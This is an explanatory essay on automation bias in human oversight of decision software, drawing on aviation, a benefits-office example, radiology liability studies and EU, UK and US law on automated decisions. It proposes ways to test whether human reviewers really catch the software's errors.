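Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than most industries. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand when conditions allow. Airline pilots must also show in regular simulator checks that they can still handle the aircraft, and US rules require them to have made recent take-offs and landings before they carry passengers.

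Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) give some support for this practice. They had airline pilots fly approaches by hand in a simulator and found that pilots with less recent practice, such as those on long-haul routes, flew less precisely. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they could still control the aircraft mostly well, even if they seldom practised. The pilots had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step of the route and recognising a failed instrument.

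The second result is more useful for a benefits office. An officer who clicks through claims every day stays quick at using the screen, but needs separate practice in working out what a payslip means. These studies do not show how many accidents manual practice prevents.

### Practice without the machine

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of routine or simulated work without AI. In the Polish study, 47 per cent of the examinations in the three months analysed after the AI was introduced were unaided, far more than most offices would schedule, yet unaided detection still fell. If the AI caused that fall, regular unaided work did not prevent it, which is a reason not to rely on such work alone. Unaided work on live cases can also deprive the people concerned of a better decision, so an office may prefer to use closed files.

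Having officers record their own answer before they see the software's, in a random share of cases, avoids this problem because they can still use the software's answer to correct their own. The experiments described earlier did not test whether this preserves skills.

A random share of cases may also give too little practice in rare problems. Suppose an officer handles 60 claims a day and answers first on 12 of them. If one claim in 50 involves uneven pay, he practises averaging it about once every four working days. If only one claim in 1,000 does, he practises about once every 83 working days. The office should therefore choose some of the practice cases deliberately.

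Practice teaches little if nobody tells the officer whether he was right. With closed files, he can be told immediately, and shown which document settled the claim. But feedback doesn't stop people from following a machine. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid people for each correct answer and told them whether they had been right. Accuracy improved, but wrong advice from the chatbot still lowered it.

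Some experimental evidence supports showing people the machine's failures during training. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The benefits office could show new officers a real refusal like the cleaner's before they start and let them find the mistake. A general warning that the software can be wrong gives them much less to look for. Because this was a small laboratory study, the office should repeat the exercise and test whether the effect lasts.

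Designers can also build aids that teach. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students ordinary practice materials, a standard chatbot, or a tutoring chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help instead of answers. The standard chatbot raised practice marks by 48 per cent and the tutoring version by 127 per cent. In an exam without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than those who had practised without a chatbot, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as that group. The hints largely removed the harm, but the gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

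An aid for the officer could work the same way, asking him which weeks each payment covers before it displays the average. That would be tedious on all 60 claims a day, so it suits his first months and the practice cases.

### Measuring the change

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measuring the change in unaided performance through periodic tests without AI:

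drift rate = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between the tests

If caseworkers get 70 per cent of test cases right in January and 66 per cent in July, their drift rate is about −0.67 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida tried the measure only in a computer simulation, but the calculation is simple enough for any office to use.

A small decline in one caseworker's skill is hard to distinguish from statistical noise. If she judges 100 cases in each test, the 95 per cent confidence interval around a four-point drop is about 13 points either way. If 30 caseworkers each judge 50 cases per test, the interval for the whole group is about 3.3 points either way, or somewhat wider because cases judged by the same person are not independent. The office can therefore detect a general decline long before it can identify who is declining. It also needs to run the first test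 before the software arrives, because it cannot reconstruct that baseline later.

### When an office can let a skill go

Van de Sande and colleagues do not think every loss of skill is harmful. They describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors who no longer scan every frame for growths may pay more attention to viewing the whole bowel and deciding what to do about what they find. They compare this to using calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills people need if the automation is unavailable, works poorly or misleads them.

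Arithmetic gives this view some support. Suppose an aid raises detection from 28.4 to 36.5 per cent, as the randomised trials suggest, while unaided detection falls to 22.4 per cent. Patients as a group are better off if the aid is used in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. But this assumes that aided detection stays at 36.5 per cent while the doctors' own skill declines. Aided detection in Poland was 25.3 per cent, and at that level the aid would not make up for the loss even if it were used in every examination.

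An aid can also be wrong even if it is available every day. An officer can safely forget how to do long division because calculators rarely make mistakes and he can usually tell when he has pressed the wrong key. But he can't correct the software's refusal of the cleaner's claim unless he can tell which weeks a payment covers. If his job is to check the output, he has to keep the skills that checking requires, even if the software never breaks down.

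For other skills, the office can consider how quickly someone would need them. If the software stops working, a claim can usually wait a day while an officer looks up the averaging rule, but a pilot has to take over as soon as the autopilot disconnects. Not every officer needs to keep every skill. The office could keep a small group who regularly decide whole claims unaided, take over when the software stops and train recruits. This group could also supply the correct answers for tests of the software, since officers who learned the work from the software are likely to repeat the software's mistakes.

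## Give the person authority, and meet the law's requirements

An office's targets and the way it assigns blame can make a well-designed screen ineffective. An officer may know from the payslips that refusing the cleaner's application is wrong, but if his manager questions every override and never questions an acceptance, he has good reason to confirm the refusal anyway.

### What it costs to disagree

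The officer can make two kinds of mistake: overriding a right output or following a wrong one. Let *O* be what the first costs him in blame, *A* what the second costs him, and *q* the chance, as he sees it, that the output is wrong. He expects to pay (1 − *q*)*O* if he overrides and *qA* if he accepts. If he only wants to avoid blame, he overrides when:

*q* > *O*/(*O* + *A*)

In an earlier example, 60 of the 78 refusals with a double payday were wrong, so an officer who notices two paydays can be 77 per cent sure the refusal is wrong. The table shows how he would treat those 78 claims.

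| Blame for a wrong override | How sure he must be that the output is wrong | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for a wrong acceptance | 50% | Overrides all 78 |
| Three times as much | 75% | Overrides all 78 |
| Four times as much | 80% | Confirms all 78, including 60 mistakes |
| Some, with none for a wrong acceptance | No level is enough | Confirms all 78 |

Real officers also care about claimants, and few would work out the odds. But the last row is more realistic than it looks, because an override leaves a record that a manager can question, while wrongly accepting the algorithm's output usually comes to light only if the claimant complains.

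*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU institutions' data protection supervisor (EDPS), notes that people may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it proves right. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, writes that if an organisation treats a decision as the algorithm's, anyone who departs from it takes on responsibility they could have avoided by agreeing.

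From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined how much help each person could get. Advisers could change a profile, but Jędrzej Niklas reported for AlgorithmWatch in 2019 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes heavy workloads, too little training, no clear guidelines on when to override, and a display that made it hard to judge whether a profile suited the person. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

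The low rate of changes limits how many errors the advisers can have corrected, though it does not prove that the profiles were wrong. If ten profiles in 100 were wrong, advisers who changed one in 100 corrected at most a tenth of the errors. A better screen would not have helped much where managers, who were themselves afraid of blame, had forbidden changes.

Targets can have the same effect without any prohibition. Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices from 2016 to 2019. It often spread a year's income evenly over every fortnight, which created false debts for people whose earnings varied. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume more than accuracy.

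Staff may also pursue their employer's aims even when no one has set them a target. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when the company had only implied what it wanted.

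An office can change these incentives by checking acceptances as often as overrides. If managers review 20 of each every month and respond to both kinds of mistake the same way, the officer needs to be only about 50 per cent sure before he overrides. Managers should also judge him by what he could have known. An officer who granted a claim after checking the payslips made a reasonable decision, even if a second employer's records turn up a month later.

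Someone also has to be able to change the system. In 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. An officer who reports that the software misreads four-weekly pay is in a similar position if his report goes to a help desk that can't change the software. The office should name someone who can correct the rule, and should set a deadline for that person to reply.

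### Making people answer for their decisions

Staff who answer to nobody, on the other hand, may stop paying attention. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), again with students on a simulated flight task and an imperfect aid. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Those accountable for their response times or the tracking task did not show the same benefit. Holding staff accountable for cases per hour is therefore unlikely to make their judgement more careful, and may make it less careful.

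*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result in a simulated combat task. Fifty-two students identified targets with an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not among students who were accountable for their performance.

Professional pilots did not respond this way in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues described earlier. Pilots may already feel answerable for their flying, so one more instruction changes little, while a student in a laboratory starts with almost nothing at stake. If so, accountability may help most in offices where nobody has ever asked about an individual decision.

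The conditions of the experiments are also unusual. In the thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) points out that earlier researchers were present as authority figures, and that nobody knows how long the effect lasts. The thesis cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helped most when people learned of it before they decided and did not know their audience's views. The second condition is usually missing in offices, where staff know very well what their manager thinks.

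People can prepare for an audience by guessing what it wants. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. For example, an officer who expects his manager to trust the software can satisfy her by following its recommendation.

An office can apply these findings by telling officers in advance that someone will ask about a random few of their decisions each week. The questioner asks which evidence settled the claim, whether the officer accepted or overrode the software's recommendation. She doesn't reveal that recommendation or her own opinion until the officer has answered. The wording on the screen may matter too. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that an interface can weaken users' sense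 of responsibility. "You are refusing this claim" makes the officer's part clearer than "System decision: refuse", although an office would have to test whether the wording changes what officers do.

### What mock jurors think of radiologists

Doctors who use AI have to consider how a court might judge them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist sued for missing an abnormality. They considered the radiologist more culpable when an AI had found the abnormality. Lead author Michael Bernstein said that missing something the AI found could be worse for the radiologist than missing it without using AI.

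Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* also reports that mock jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had made the same mistake. Jurors who react in these ways blame a radiologist more for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly accepting its output, as in the lower rows of the table above. A radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit therefore has a reason to agree with the AI, whether it flags a scan or clears it.

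Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong reduced the blame they placed on the radiologist. This makes sense, because a flag is weak evidence if most flags are false alarms. If an AI flags 50 scans and only ten of those patients have a bleed, a juror who knows this can see why a careful radiologist might dismiss a flag.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people in two groups judged a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases. Nearly 75 per cent found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, with the AI's result, compared with 53 per cent when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the result. If the groups were about equal in size, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is roughly 11 to 33 percentage points.

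These people read a short description, without lawyers, witnesses or a discussion with other jurors, so the percentages don't predict verdicts, but they show that the order of steps can affect blame separately from accuracy. The trials described earlier found no clear evidence that answering first makes doctors more accurate, and a hurried second look would produce the same reassuring record as a careful one. A hospital that adopts two readings to protect itself in court still has to measure whether they help patients.

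### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest person often takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was closed and acted in ways that made the accident worse. Early accounts emphasized their errors more than the misleading panel.

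The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is harder to judge. A self-driving Uber test car hit her while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. Crash investigators blamed the driver's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision and its failure to guard against the complacency the job produces. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

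She could have put the phone down, so she had some control and it would be wrong to treat her only as a scapegoat. But Uber had given her a task at which people predictably fail. Elish argues from cases like these and doesn't measure how often blame falls on the wrong person. Studies of warning systems give the idea some experimental support. In them, outside observers could overestimate how much a user had contributed to the outcome, and so blame users who had been right to trust the system.

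An office can look for a crumple zone, a person who would be blamed for errors she had little power to prevent, before anything goes wrong. It can pick one decision and check what the signer could have seen, how long she had, and whether an override would have changed the result. If a doctor has ten seconds to sign 50 denials, her signature mainly determines whom people will blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends that reviews after an error examine the alerts, procedures and communication channels instead of starting with why the operator didn't stop it.

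### European data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

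Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In guidelines finalised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot escape the article by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computed profile, with no real influence on the result, doesn't count, so an office can't avoid the article by hiring someone to click "Confirm".

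In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended the article to companies that only supply a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay. A woman who had been refused a loan wanted to know more about her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse the contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost every case. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only SCHUFA could give.

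Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the judgment as covering cases where a person has real power to decide but relies decisively on the score. The Court did not set a rate of agreement with the score that would show such reliance, and agreement alone would be a poor test. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases, but some of them may have reached the same conclusion from their own interviews. An assessor can test for reliance by changing the score, keeping the rest of the file the same, and checking whether the decision changes.

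### The United Kingdom

The cleaner's office is in the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR and is not bound by the SCHUFA judgment. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

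The Act also makes full automation easier. Organisations may now take most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An office that cannot provide a real review now has more freedom to say openly that its decisions are automated, and to make its staff available to claimants.

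If the office says that an officer decides, older principles of public law also apply. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) identifies several grounds on which a court might overturn a decision by an official who merely followed a machine. The official may have ignored relevant considerations or failed to make reasonable inquiries, such as asking about the cleaner's pay dates. He may also have "fettered his discretion" by giving up a choice the law required him to make. In a 1970 case, a court quashed a planning decision because the responsible minister had in effect let another minister decide. Kazim and Tomlinson stressed that courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias.

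### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires *providers*, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

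Article 26 requires *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers also control workload, targets and supervision, which all affect automation bias, but the Act gives only providers an explicit duty concerning that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share this duty.

Laux and Ruschemeier also fear that providers will only display a notice about automation bias, which they consider insufficient because the Act requires oversight to be effective. Enforcing that standard would be hard. A single decision can seldom prove bias, so a court would probably rely on experts who examine the working conditions, the information given to staff and the time stamps on decisions. They also warn that measures against automation bias can go too far and make staff reject good outputs.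 Providers may have an incentive to encourage this, because the Act mentions only over-reliance.

Some systems are exempt from these duties because their providers judge that they pose no significant risk, and no authority checks that judgement in advance. One exemption covers certain systems that check a completed human assessment and are not meant to influence it without proper human review. But people can change a correct answer after seeing a machine's, as some participants in the heart-sound study apparently did.

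The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet started. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as benefits software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that meeting the AI Act's requirements won't prevent a decision from counting as automated under Article 22.

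### The US rule on clinical software

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), provided that those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the exemption wouldn't cover the radiologists' AI.

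The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which data it needs, how it reaches its recommendations, how well it performed in validation, and which facts about the patient are missing. Software for time-critical decisions falls outside the exemption because clinicians would have no time to review this information.

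In the previous version, from 2022, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of one specific answer. Under the new version, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This spares clinicians from reading options that make no sense, but it also allows the kind of output that is easiest to adopt without thinking. The guidance is not binding, and it covers whether clinicians are able to review the basis for a recommendation, not whether they do so on a busy ward.

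### Checks on a real interface

An assessor can turn most of these rules into tasks for ordinary staff at an ordinary hour.

| Rule | What the assessor does | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision (GDPR guidelines, AI Act Article 26) | Has an officer override a test claim and follows it through to the letter and the payment | A manager must approve it, or another department acts on the original output |
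| Considering all relevant data (GDPR guidelines) | Compares the time of each decision with the times at which the officer opened documents | Most decisions come before anyone opens the payslips |
| "Draws strongly" (SCHUFA) | Gives matched groups of staff the same files with different scores | Decisions follow the score whatever the file contains |
| Meaningful involvement (UK) | Asks staff which fact outside the profile could change their decision, then adds that fact to a test file | They can name none, or the decision stays the same |
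| Awareness of automation bias (AI Act Article 14) | Plants wrong outputs among test cases | Staff can define automation bias but miss the errors |
| Disregarding an output and stopping the system (AI Act Article 14) | Asks a recent recruit to do both without help | The recruit can't find the control or is afraid to use it |
| Independent review (FDA) | Gives a clinician the screen and the usual time, and asks what supports the recommendation and what is missing | The clinician can only repeat the recommendation |

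Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that an office complies with the law, because courts haven't yet interpreted much of it. But the checks reveal more than a policy document stating that "a trained officer makes the final decision".

### Green's objection

Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests people can't. People struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm's outputs are, and they often override them in the wrong cases. Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work gives false reassurance and makes a faulty system look acceptable. The agency can say the person in charge is responsible, and the vendor can say its product only advises.

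*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second point. In its experiment, 223 people answered questions about a city that looks for illegal holiday rentals, using either software alone or software and a human together. People saw the combination as more capable and more benevolent, and those who saw the decision-maker as more capable also tended to see the process as fairer. Participants only read a description, so mentioning a human improved their opinion without any evidence that the human caught errors.

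Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show by experiment that its planned oversight works. The public could then review this evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Green's first claim may be too general. The Allegheny call workers were less likely to follow scores that a fault had distorted, and they had information of their own. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people oversee algorithms badly when they have no information beyond what the algorithm uses, or have no time to use what they know. This still counts against many existing arrangements, but it also suggests changes designers could make, such as giving people more information and the time to use it.

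Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that a person may be involved in a decision to correct errors, to explain the decision, or to treat the person affected with respect. They want lawmakers to specify the intended role. A test of error detection would not show whether an officer listened to the cleaner, but an agency that gives explanation or respect as its reason for involving him should have to show that claimants can reach him.

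Johann Laux shares Green's doubts but proposes to design oversight around them. The EDPS summarises his principles of "institutionalised distrust", which include written justification for using a system, rotating overseers, shared decisions, and published results from tests of the oversight. His approach keeps human reviewers without assuming that any one of them is competent or impartial. Like Green's proposal, it requires agencies to justify the system and provide evidence.

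A more practical objection is that testing takes staff time. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers to have little appetite for making it compulsory. A test with 300 planted errors, at a realistic rate of one wrong output in ten, needs 3,000 test claims. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 300 hours, plus the time to prepare the cases. For an office that should be spending 50 hours a day on proper reviews, 300 hours is six days' work. A small office could not manage this alone, but several offices with the same software and similar staffing could share a test.

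Green's proposal also requires proof only from agencies that want to add an algorithm. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse decisions than the software, and nobody had required them to prove their accuracy first. If approval takes two years, people may face worse decisions during that time than they would have with the algorithm. The agency could shorten the delay by running the software on live claims without showing its outputs to the officers deciding them, while other staff test the planned review on closed files. The trial would add no risk for claimants, and the public could compare the office's existing error rate with the new one.
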